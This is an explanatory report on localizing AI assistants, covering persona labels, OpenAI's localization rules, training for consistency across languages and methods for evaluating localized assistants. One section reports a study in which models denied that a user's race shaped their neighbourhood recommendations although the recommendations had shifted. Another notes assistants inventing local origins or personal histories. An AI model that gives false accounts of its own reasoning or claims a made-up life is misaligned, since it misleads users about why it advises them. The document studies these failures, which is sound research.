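Better local training data helps fill gaps in a model's knowledge of a country. According to Communications of the ACM, Indic languages made up 25% of the training data for Param 1, a model from India's BharatGen project, compared with about 0.01% in large mainstream models. A model trained this way should be more accurate about Indian schools and festivals. But better data about a country does not identify which of its many kinds of people is using the assistant.

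If users choose for themselves, the menu should offer ways of answering, such as "blunt" or "Nigerian Pidgin", because a menu of ethnic characters would bring the stereotypes back. But many people never open the settings, so the default still matters.

Asking the user is the most accurate remedy, but also the most tiresome. The assistant should ask only when the answer would change its advice, and only for the relevant fact. If a user wants help choosing a wedding gift, for example, it is reasonable to ask which country the wedding is in, but almost never to ask about the user's ethnicity.

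If the assistant guesses the user's identity anyway, it can say so. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation and let the user control whether it does. To see whether models were open about this, they asked the model after each recommendation whether the user's race had influenced it. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, grouped by the model's answer. The first column shows the results for requests that gave no clue to race.

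| Model | No clue to race (%) | Model denied that race mattered (%) | Model admitted that race mattered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4 | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 | 11.7 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The denials were false on average, because the accompanying recommendations had still shifted by 1.5 to 6.5 points. The models usually admitted the large shifts that occurred when users stated their race, but they admitted an influence at most 7.7% of the time when users only hinted at it. The researchers describe a significant bias in the recommendations that came with denials in every model, but it was sometimes tiny. For Black users asking GPT-4o mini about universities, the share was 11.18% after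 a denial and 11.17% with no clue to race.

The hints are also hard to interpret. In one, the user mentions volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. A model that then suggests a Black neighbourhood may be guessing the user's race or responding to an interest the user has just expressed. Dialect is a cleaner test because it reveals something about the speaker without adding a preference. It had minimal effect on the recommendations, but it did affect the descriptions. Although all the users had given the same transport needs, the models' explanations stressed subways and buses for users writing in a Black dialect and access by car for those writing in an Asian one.

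These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be more open. A deeper problem is that a model generates an account of its own reasons just as it generates other text, as Liv did when describing its creators. An operator would get better evidence by running the request again without the clue and showing the user both lists. This doubles the cost, which may be acceptable for a decision such as where to live.

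OpenAI's current rules require honesty about such guesses. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that under the October 2026 Model Spec, the model must separate what users said from what it inferred, and must reveal an assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive. It must also answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the model should work context in "silently or naturally" where possible. Users who don't ask may therefore never be told about a guess, which falls short of what Kantharuban and colleagues want.

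### OpenAI's rules for localized products

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI also published rules on localization. When it launched its programme for governments, OpenAI (2025) had promised each country a customised ChatGPT, "localized in their language and for their culture", which a government might take to mean a chatbot that shares its view of history. Under the rules, localization includes local languages and accents, local law, and cultural norms and values. In OpenAI's own consumer products, it may affect language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, and it must be equally open about anything added.

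The limits build on the levels of authority that the October 2025 version of the Model Spec assigns to instructions (OpenAI, 2025). Even an indirect request can override instructions at the lowest level, called guidelines, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. Localization may also override guidelines, but it may override higher-level instructions only to comply with the law. The principle of keeping an objective point of view is one of these higher-level instructions.

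Under these rules, ChatGPT could describe a disputed border in Arabic or Hebrew, more or less formally, but it would have to present the same facts in the same balance. It could still give different prices in Lagos and London, because the prices themselves differ. The February rules do not settle cases where advice is not purely factual, such as whether to encourage an anxious user to see a therapist against the family's wishes. In that case, "reflecting cultural norms and values" might favour one answer and concern for the user's health another.

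OpenAI's rules also leave a large gap. Some prohibitions, such as those on mass surveillance and manipulation, apply wherever its models run, but the rule about facts covers only the products it offers directly to consumers. Developers who build on its models are encouraged, but not required, to follow that rule. The protection would therefore be weakest in a chatbot that a government or company built for itself, where the pressure to change the balance of facts may be greatest.

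OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October 2026 version, which reorganises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. According to Mowshowitz, the section containing the localization rule is unchanged. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI removed most of its rules on style and added guidance on social norms. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. The changes let users and developers decide more of an assistant's manner but keep the protection for facts. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

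The February rules set a behavioural standard. They don't forbid giving ChatGPT an Estonian name or personality, but they limit how such a personality could change its answers. A persona that made ChatGPT omit or slant facts would break the rules, whatever the operator intended.

### Training the behaviour directly

The study by Resck and colleagues partly tests whether developers can train local behaviour into a model instead of prompting for an identity. They start from a familiar failure in which a model that has been told a user is from Britain answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They want the answer to stay the same in every language.

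Their training method has three steps.

1. The model answers the same multiple-choice question, with no country mentioned, in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.
2. The most common answer becomes the target, as long as at least two languages chose it and no other answer tied with it.
3. Further training teaches the model to prefer that answer to the alternatives in all eight languages.

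They measured consistency with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. If *P*ₒ is the proportion of pairs of languages that give the same answer and *P*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, the score is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

If 60% of pairs agreed and chance alone would produce 25%, κ would be 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. The researchers count every invalid answer as a disagreement, so a model cannot improve its score by writing nonsense.

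They compared the training with three simpler methods. Persona prompts told the model, for example, "You are a person from Mexico". Few-shot prompts gave it examples of questions answered the same way in different languages. Steering added the typical effect of a persona prompt directly to the model's internal activity. The persona and steering scores are averages over eight nationalities.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
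|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Few-shot prompting | 0.351 | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| Steering | 0.309 | 0.412 | 0.581 |
| Persona prompt | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
| Training | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.658 |
| Training and persona prompt | 0.409 | 0.473 | 0.664 |

Training improved consistency by 0.07 to 0.10, more than any of the simpler methods. Steering had almost no effect. Persona prompts helped a little on average, but the effect depended on the persona's nationality. In Qwen and Llama, an American persona gave the most consistent answers, while an Indonesian persona gave less consistent answers than no persona.

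But a consistent answer can still be wrong for the country. A model that gave Mexican users the American answer in all eight languages would score perfectly on consistency. The researchers also checked how often a persona's answers matched its country. With a persona prompt alone, the three models matched 42.4%, 49.9% and 58.4% of the time, in the order of the table. After training, with the same prompts, they matched 43.2%, 43.1% and 55.9% of the time. The training did not improve the match, and in Llama it made it noticeably worse. Llama also lost 7.8 points on questions about the customs of the countries used in training, although a softer version of the method recovered most of its losses.

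The results show that training can instil a general habit in a model more effectively than prompting with a label can. They don't show that training makes a model more useful in Mexico, because the training didn't target Mexican answers. A fairer test of the behavioural approach would train a model on answers that Mexicans had checked, then compare the result with both a persona prompt and the prompt "The user is from Mexico". The second comparison would matter because Resck and colleagues meant to represent the user's identity, but their prompt gave that identity to the model.

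They also warn that someone could misuse such training to impose one culture's answers on everyone. They recommend it only when the user's culture is explicit, because otherwise adapting to the language is often sensible.

### Four hard cases

**A role-play the user requests.** A novelist asks an assistant to speak as a grandmother from Oaxaca to try out a scene. The novelist knows that the grandmother and her childhood stories are fiction, so the assistant's claims to be Oaxacan deceive nobody. The assistant should play the part, but drop it when the user sincerely asks whether it is an AI or wants real advice about a medicine the grandmother has mentioned. Caricature is still a risk, and a cliché that reaches the published novel will affect people who never agreed to the role-play. The assistant can reduce this risk by asking the novelist for details such as the grandmother's trade, her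 politics and what is worrying her this week.

A student of Yoruba might ask an AI tutor to help them practise haggling with a market trader in Ibadan. Giving the tutor an identity has an educational purpose here, because people speak differently to traders, aunts and officials. The tutor should play the trader, then step out of the role to correct the student, so that the student doesn't mistake a trader's joke for a rule of grammar. Learners are especially vulnerable to errors because, as the linguist Emily Bender points out in the article from Communications of the ACM, an outsider may take a model's language for authentic where a native speaker would notice the difference. Yoruba speakers should therefore check the lessons. The lessons should also include many different traders.

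Suppose a bank gives its telephone assistant a Lagos accent. OpenAI treats local accents as an ordinary part of localization. This seems right, since every voice has an accent and a London one would be no more neutral. The bank should let callers choose the voice, and it should get the actor's consent for the specific use. Anila Bisha says Albania's government did not get such consent from her. The bank should not give the assistant a life story, though callers will still imagine a person from somewhere, and the bank can't entirely prevent that.

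Suppose an association of speakers of a small Nigerian language builds an assistant, gives it a traditional name and has it refer to "our proverbs". The association is entitled to say "our", whereas an outside company would be claiming a heritage it lacked. The assistant can reasonably speak for the association, much as a museum guide written by its members would. The assistant still should not claim a personal history, such as having had a grandmother. Saying "Members of the association wrote and checked these answers" would be true and would give users a better reason to trust it.

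Giving a community control of a model does not guarantee that its members will agree about it. Communications of the ACM mentions disputes over who should govern such a model and what it should contain, as well as shortages of money and unbiased data. Elders may want to leave out slang that teenagers use every day, and members abroad may remember customs that people at home have abandoned. An assistant that presents a single official version of the culture could hide these differences, even if members wrote every word. Its builders could show where members disagree, but outsiders have little standing to insist on it.

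## How to evaluate a localized assistant

An operator who is unsure whether to put "You are a Yoruba man from Lagos" in a system prompt can test what harm the label does and whether it improves an assistant that already has good instructions about local prices, law and customs. This test is narrower than most published experiments, which compare a label with no label or one label with another.

### Crossing the instructions with the label

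The test compares four versions of the assistant, with a system prompt that contains behavioural instructions, an identity label, both or neither. The instructions could be "The user lives in Lagos. Use current local prices, Nigerian law and local customs." The label is "You are a Yoruba man from Lagos." The model, the language, the questions and the rest of the system prompt stay the same. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also uses one prompt structure and changes only the guidance about who is answering.

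The language has to stay the same throughout a test because it can affect the results far more than the identity does, as it did for Llama 3.3 on questions about Igbo culture. An operator that serves people in both English and Yoruba should run the whole test once in each language.

With only four versions, the team still can't separate the effect of being told to be Yoruba from the effect of being told to be anyone. The team also needs a placebo persona, such as "You are a man whose favourite planet is Saturn", which has the same form and gender as the Yoruba label but is irrelevant to Lagos. Adding the placebo with and without the behavioural instructions brings the number of versions to six.

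Comparing the identity label with a placebo persona, such as a Saturn enthusiast, isolates the effect of the identity, provided both prompts include the behavioural instructions. The operator should base its decision on a comparison of the label with no persona, again with the instructions in both prompts, because the placebo is not a candidate for release. The placebo still helps explain the result, because if it does as much harm as the label, a different persona will probably not help.

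A "no persona" baseline can also be set up in different ways. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tells the model to answer "without adopting a culture or persona", but that instruction might itself change the answers. For a product, the better baseline is the real system prompt with the identity label deleted.

The team should write several versions of each text and average the results. Lutz and colleagues counted in earlier research nine common ways of wording a persona prompt. The placebo should also have several versions, each with a different planet or house number.

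### The experiment with planets and house numbers

The placebo idea comes from *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024), which borrowed it from drug trials. Patients in a control group take a pill with no active ingredient, so that researchers can subtract the effect of taking any pill at all. Most studies of culture in language models had left out this control, including the one in which card-playing agents lost under an African persona.

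The researchers described an imagined person to each model using one detail at a time. Four kinds of detail were cultural: country, name, favourite food and the word used for a relative. Five were placebos: an illness, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 values and five wordings. For each description, four models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) answered 50 questions from each of four collections. The answers should depend on culture in only two of the collections. Each model gave 270,000 answers in total.

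If the models understood the details, their answers should have changed mainly when cultural details were added to cultural questions. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. In the other three models, the placebos changed answers about as much as the cultural details did. On science questions, Llama changed up to 15 of its 50 answers. It changed 7 for a person from India but 14 for a person who liked biryani, so the changes did not follow any consistent idea of Indian culture.

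One ethics question concerned someone who picked a neighbour's prized roses. Llama judged the sentence's grammar and called it acceptable when the imagined person was learning the programming language Groovy, but judged the morality of the act and called it unacceptable when the person was learning Java.

The experiment measured how much answers varied, not whether they got worse, and three of the four models were weak even by the standards of 2024. Some placebos were imperfect, since an illness could reasonably change an answer. A planet or a house number would be a safer placebo. GPT-4's better result suggests that the problem shrinks in stronger models, but later evidence is mixed. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and Claude on two rating tasks. Irrelevant details sometimes shifted the ratings more than demographic details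 did, but only demographic details shifted them systematically. A team should therefore look at the direction of a change as well as its size.

### What to measure

An assistant can improve in one respect and get worse in another, so a single score is not enough. These seven outcomes cover the main benefits and harms.

| Outcome | What to ask | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without cultural content | Mathematics, science and software problems | Share of correct answers |
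| Local correctness | Prices, law, procedures and customs in Lagos | Share of points on a checklist that local people wrote |
| Caricature | Everyday topics, such as a broken router | Exaggeration score and ratings by local readers |
| Spread | Questions on which local people differ | Distance from the real distribution of answers |
| Membership claims | Questions that are not about the assistant | Share of replies that claim a local origin or life |
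| Stability of facts | The same question for users in several places | Share of facts that stay the same, or change, as they should |
| Reliance | Advice that the team knows to be right or wrong | Share that users accept, counted separately for each |

**Local correctness.** A checklist for the wedding question might give points for mentioning a joint office gift, taking the aso-ebi into account and warning against spraying banknotes. The answers need dates because they can become outdated. *Location Not Found* (2026), which tests knowledge of facts such as tax dates and mains voltage in 49 places, warns that new laws may make its own answers wrong. The checklist should also separate what the assistant knows from how it behaves. *Cultural Compass* (2026) distinguishes norms that apply only between people, such as dining etiquette, from those that apply to a conversation with an AI. An assistant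 in Lagos has to know the norms for wedding guests, but it doesn't have to follow them itself.

The exaggeration score works well for comparing caricature across the six versions. It places a reply between ordinary talk about the topic and generic talk about the group. Local readers are still necessary because a reply can be a stereotype without mentioning identity, but they won't always agree. In *InsideOut* (2025), two experts judged whether interview scripts took an insider's or an outsider's position on a culture. Their agreement was about 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

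**Spread.** Suppose that 50% of wedding guests in Lagos would give cash, 30% would join an office collection and 20% would count the fabric as their gift. (These figures are invented.) The team asks the assistant the same question many times, and it recommends cash in 90% of replies, the collection in 10% and the fabric in none. If *p* is the share of people who choose each option and *q* is the assistant's share, the distance between them is

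½ Σ |*p* − *q*| = ½ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4,

where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) avoids the repeated questions by reading the probability that the model gives to every answer at once, which works only if the provider reveals these probabilities. A low distance is also the wrong goal for advice. An assistant that picked one of the three customs at random in the right proportions would score perfectly, while a single reply that explained all three would be more useful. The team should give such replies credit separately.

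**Membership claims.** Llama 3 opened some answers in the placebo experiment with "Hola! As a person from Argentina", although the questions had nothing to do with Argentina. If a team finds no such claims in *n* replies, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 replies, that limit is 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 false claims in a million replies.

A test should check that the assistant changes the answers that depend on the user's location and no others. When a user moves from Lagos to London, the assistant should give a different tax deadline but the same date for Nigeria's independence. The test needs both kinds of question, because an assistant that ignored location would pass a test of fixed facts alone.

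To measure reliance, a localization team should separately count how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The quiz with African American English and Queer slang did not do this. If a Yoruba persona raises acceptance of right advice from 70% to 80% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, users trust the assistant more but are no better at telling good advice from bad.

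### A worked example

Suppose a team gets the following results for three of the outcomes. All the scores are invented.

| Behavioural instructions | Persona | Local correctness (%) | Caricature | Accuracy without cultural content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 62 | 0.10 | 80 |
| No | Placebo | 62 | 0.11 | 78 |
| No | Yoruba label | 70 | 0.41 | 78 |
| Yes | None | 84 | 0.12 | 80 |
| Yes | Placebo | 84 | 0.12 | 78 |
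| Yes | Yoruba label | 84 | 0.37 | 78 |

A team that tested only prompts without instructions would see the label raise local correctness from 62% to 70%, and would probably keep it. But with the instructions in place, local correctness is 84% with or without the label. The label was only a weak substitute for the instructions, perhaps leading the model to give prices in naira. Statisticians call this an interaction, here (84 − 84) − (70 − 62) = −8 percentage points.

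With the instructions, the Yoruba label raises caricature from 0.12 to 0.37, while the placebo persona, a man who likes Saturn, leaves it at 0.12. The Yoruba identity is therefore responsible for the caricature. Both personas lower accuracy by two points, so the Yoruba identity isn't responsible for that loss. Replacing the Yoruba man with a bank clerk might remove the caricature but still leave the assistant slightly worse at arithmetic. On these results, the operator should not give the assistant a persona.

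The decision would be harder if the label had raised local correctness from 84% to 90%. The team could look at which questions had improved, add the missing information to the instructions, and rerun the test. If the label still raised correctness after two or three rounds, it would be supplying something the team could not write down.

### How many questions are enough

Two versions that both score 84% on 50 questions could easily differ by several points in true accuracy. The team should decide before testing how large a loss it would tolerate, and use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

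Take a tolerance of 2 points and a model that gets 80% of the questions right. The team wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a label that really costs 2 points, and an 80% chance of clearing one that costs nothing. These two requirements correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per version is

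*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²,

where *p* is the accuracy and *δ* is the tolerated loss. With *p* = 0.8 and *δ* = 0.02, this gives 6.175 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 4,940 questions.

Giving both versions the same questions is much cheaper, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong add noise. If they make up a share *d* of the total, the formula becomes

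*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *δ*².

With *d* = 0.06, the team needs about 930 questions.

The 6% is an assumption, and the team should check it with a small pilot. In the placebo experiment, Llama changed up to 30% of its answers. If all of those changes had been between right and wrong, the team would need about 4,630 questions, almost as many as without pairing. Averaging several runs of each question reduces the effect of the model's randomness, but ten runs of 100 questions don't replace 1,000 different questions.

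The interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes more data. If each version gets a separate set of questions, it takes twice as many questions per version as measuring the effect of the label alone. Most teams need only a rough estimate, because their decision depends on the label's effect when the instructions are present.

### Which tasks need cultural knowledge

The test of general accuracy requires questions whose answers do not depend on culture. *Global MMLU* (2024) found that 28% of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection used in the 2023 persona experiment, require cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, and that 86.5% of those concern Western culture. It labels the other MMLU questions as culturally agnostic, so a team can use those. To screen its own questions, the team can copy the method of *The Masked Advantage* (2026), whose annotators marked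 whether each question needed local knowledge and could answer "unsure".

Current models do well on old exams, so the team should add harder problems and tasks that resemble the assistant's real work. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) provides useful examples of realistic tasks. It uses 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health care and business, based on real users' queries but without any cultural information.

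In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify cultural content in 5.6 million texts and prompts from ten datasets, most of which developers use for training. The table shows the share of items with cultural content for some common tasks.

| Task | Items with cultural content (%) |
|---|---|
| Translation | 94.6 |
| Looking up local information | 36.9 |
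| Writing emails and messages | 32.6 |
| Creative writing | 17.1 |
| Legal and administrative questions | 10.3 |
| Health questions | 3.1 |
| Coding, mathematics and technical help | 1.5 |

These figures are a poor guide for an operator deciding which tasks need cultural knowledge, because the tags record whether a text mentions a culture, not whether a good answer would differ from place to place. The tagging scheme counts translation contexts as cultural, so the 94.6% for translation is largely true by definition. The 10.3% for legal questions seems far too low, since the right answer to most of them depends on the country.

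Sahu and colleagues also asked 81 people in several countries which tasks needed better cultural awareness. Creative writing, translation and messages came first, but people's needs were spread more evenly across tasks than the examples in the tagged data were, and included technical and medical questions. Cultural content is hard to classify, even for trained readers. When three annotators sorted English examples by type of cultural content, their agreement was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

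### Existing cultural benchmarks

A team can take some of its cultural questions from existing benchmarks. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 375 papers and sorts what they measure or improve into nine abilities, including cultural knowledge, translation, agreement with values surveys, appropriate use of language and avoidance of harm. A benchmark for one ability may be a poor measure of another, so the team should choose benchmarks that match what its assistant does.

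*CulturalBench* (2024) tests knowledge of customs with 1,696 questions about 45 regions. A model picks one of four options in the easy version and judges each option true or false in the hard version, where several may be true. On one set of English questions, GPT-4o scored 90.6% in the easy version and 62.4% in the hard one. The gap suggests that a model can often find the best answer by elimination without knowing which other answers local people would also accept.

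Other benchmarks test how a model uses its knowledge. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,323 norms from 49 countries as universal or specific to a culture, and tested whether 21 models could identify how widely each norm applied. *CultureForest* (2026) found that models often have the relevant knowledge of norms but fail to reason with it. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models make countries look more alike than they are. The study tested GPT-5 first, then preregistered two of the findings and checked them in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

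Results for a single country can be fragile. CulturalBench has only 38 questions about Turkey, so each one is worth 2.6 percentage points. A prompt can also appear to help on one benchmark and do harm on another. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a cultural prompt nearly doubled Llama's score for detecting offensive Arabic, from 38.7 to 76.2, but lowered Qwen's CulturalBench scores for four of five countries, including a fall from 47.8 to 27.8 for Turkey. Because the two tests used different models, the difference in results may come from the models rather than the tasks.

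Translating an English benchmark is not enough to evaluate a localized assistant. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a test for AI agents to other languages, describes a question about returning bottles on a road trip. The Korean translation kept the American highways and imperial units. An agent can solve such a question by translating it back into English, so a correct answer doesn't show how well it serves people in Korea. The researchers then replaced the roads, units and recycling scheme with Korean ones.

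### Survey answers that depend on the format

Values surveys can be used to measure spread, and data on real people already exist, but a model's answers change easily with the format of the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its words, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

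When the models were prompted to answer as people from each country, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised by a program reduced the ratio to 1.9. Part of the gap probably arises because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model has to pick one.

An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. In a later test, GPT-4o ranked the countries when it was forced to choose, but when a neutral option was added, it chose that option every time. The ranking therefore depended on the question format, though the model may still have a preference and take a safe option when one exists.

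The crossed design gives some protection, because the team compares six versions in the same format. The team should also rotate the order of options and the type of answer across all six, in case the label has an effect in only one format. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the analysis in advance, which prevents a team from trying several formats and reporting the one that favours its product.

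An assistant's answers can closely match a country's survey results and still mislead, even when the answers are stable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly the same answers for every country, close to the middle of most scales. Those answers would match the survey results of a country whose people are near the middle, even if the model had no information about that country. The team should check that the assistant's answers differ between countries roughly as much as people's answers do.

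### Who judges the replies

Companies usually use another language model to check whether thousands of replies are locally correct. These judges are cheap but miss many errors that local readers notice. *JuICE* (2026) tested them on 1,050 replies about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two people from the relevant country marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each reply. In one story, a character in Bangladesh went to a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals.

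The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. Judges were best at finding language mistakes and factual errors. They were worst at noticing missing essential information, and even the strongest found only 19% to 31% of these omissions. Giving judges definitions and examples of each type of error helped slightly. The scores are somewhat harsh because the benchmark kept an error only if both readers agreed on it, so a judge would lose points for spotting a real problem that both readers had missed.

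A model judge can also rank replies well while scoring them all too generously. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared ratings by model judges and community representatives of AI-generated stories for five African communities. The judges' scores closely followed the representatives' for Luo stories, but for Xichangana stories the judges gave scores in the 60s while the representatives' average was 24.5. In the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, a Gemini judge was similarly generous, with averages about ten times a human annotator's on two of four criteria (0.57 and 0.51 against 0.05).

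If a judge scored all six versions too generously by the same amount, the error would cancel out when the team compared them. But a judge might give extra points for local colour, such as a reply that starts with "as a Lagos boy", and the label would then seem to improve local correctness. The team should hide the prompts from the judges and delete such phrases before scoring. It should also compare the judge's scores with local readers' scores separately for each version, because good average agreement could hide a bias towards the label.

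Model judges do much better with a written standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges decided whether replies agreed with a documented norm, and each matched the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 20 replies. When the judges disagreed with the annotators, they were usually stricter. *CURE* (2025) gave its model judge and its human raters the same scoring guide, and their scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.81. These results suggest that local people should write the checklist, a model should check thousands of replies against it, and local people should read a sample for problems the checklist omits.

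One local reader is not enough. Uzor and colleagues used only one annotator for their comparison, so part of the gap may reflect that person's strictness. If 30% of people in Lagos would object to a reply, one reader would miss the problem 70% of the time, five readers would all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten would all miss it 3% of the time. The readers should also have varied backgrounds. JuICE recruited mainly through universities and warns that it may overrepresent the errors that younger and more educated people notice. *Jury Duty* (2026) makes a related point about models used as judges, which is that agreement with human raters does not show whose judgement a model has copied.

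Disagreement among readers can itself be a finding. The Xichangana representatives had low agreement on individual scores, although they broadly agreed that the stories were inadequate. When readers disagree about a custom, the checklist should accept more than one answer instead of letting the majority decide what counts as Yoruba.

### Testing whole conversations

Most of these tests ask one question and score one reply. Real users mention their circumstances gradually, and an assistant has to work out which details matter. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that leading models could reliably infer a user's background from a conversation but did not adapt their answers to it unless the prompt guided them to. A quiz about customs would miss this failure, because the models had the knowledge. The finding also gives operators a reason to state the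 user's location in the behavioural instructions instead of hoping the model will use what it infers.

Researchers have begun to build longer tests. *CultureConverse* (2026) simulates conversations with users in East and Southeast Asia, and some of its scenarios contain a trap based on a local taboo. *CCBENCH* (2026) uses health questions in which users only hint at the norms that matter to them. But simulated users are language models and may caricature the people they represent, so a team should include some conversations with real users from Lagos.

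Long conversations matter most when testing for membership claims and caricature. An assistant may answer a question about wedding gifts correctly, then invent a cousin in Surulere ten messages later when the user starts to chat. The team should run complete conversations under all six prompts, including some in which the user becomes friendly or asks where the assistant grew up. It should score replies to such direct questions separately from unprompted claims. It should also base the sample size on the number of conversations, not messages. An assistant that has mentioned an invented cousin once is likely to mention him again, so five such messages in one conversation are not five independent failures.
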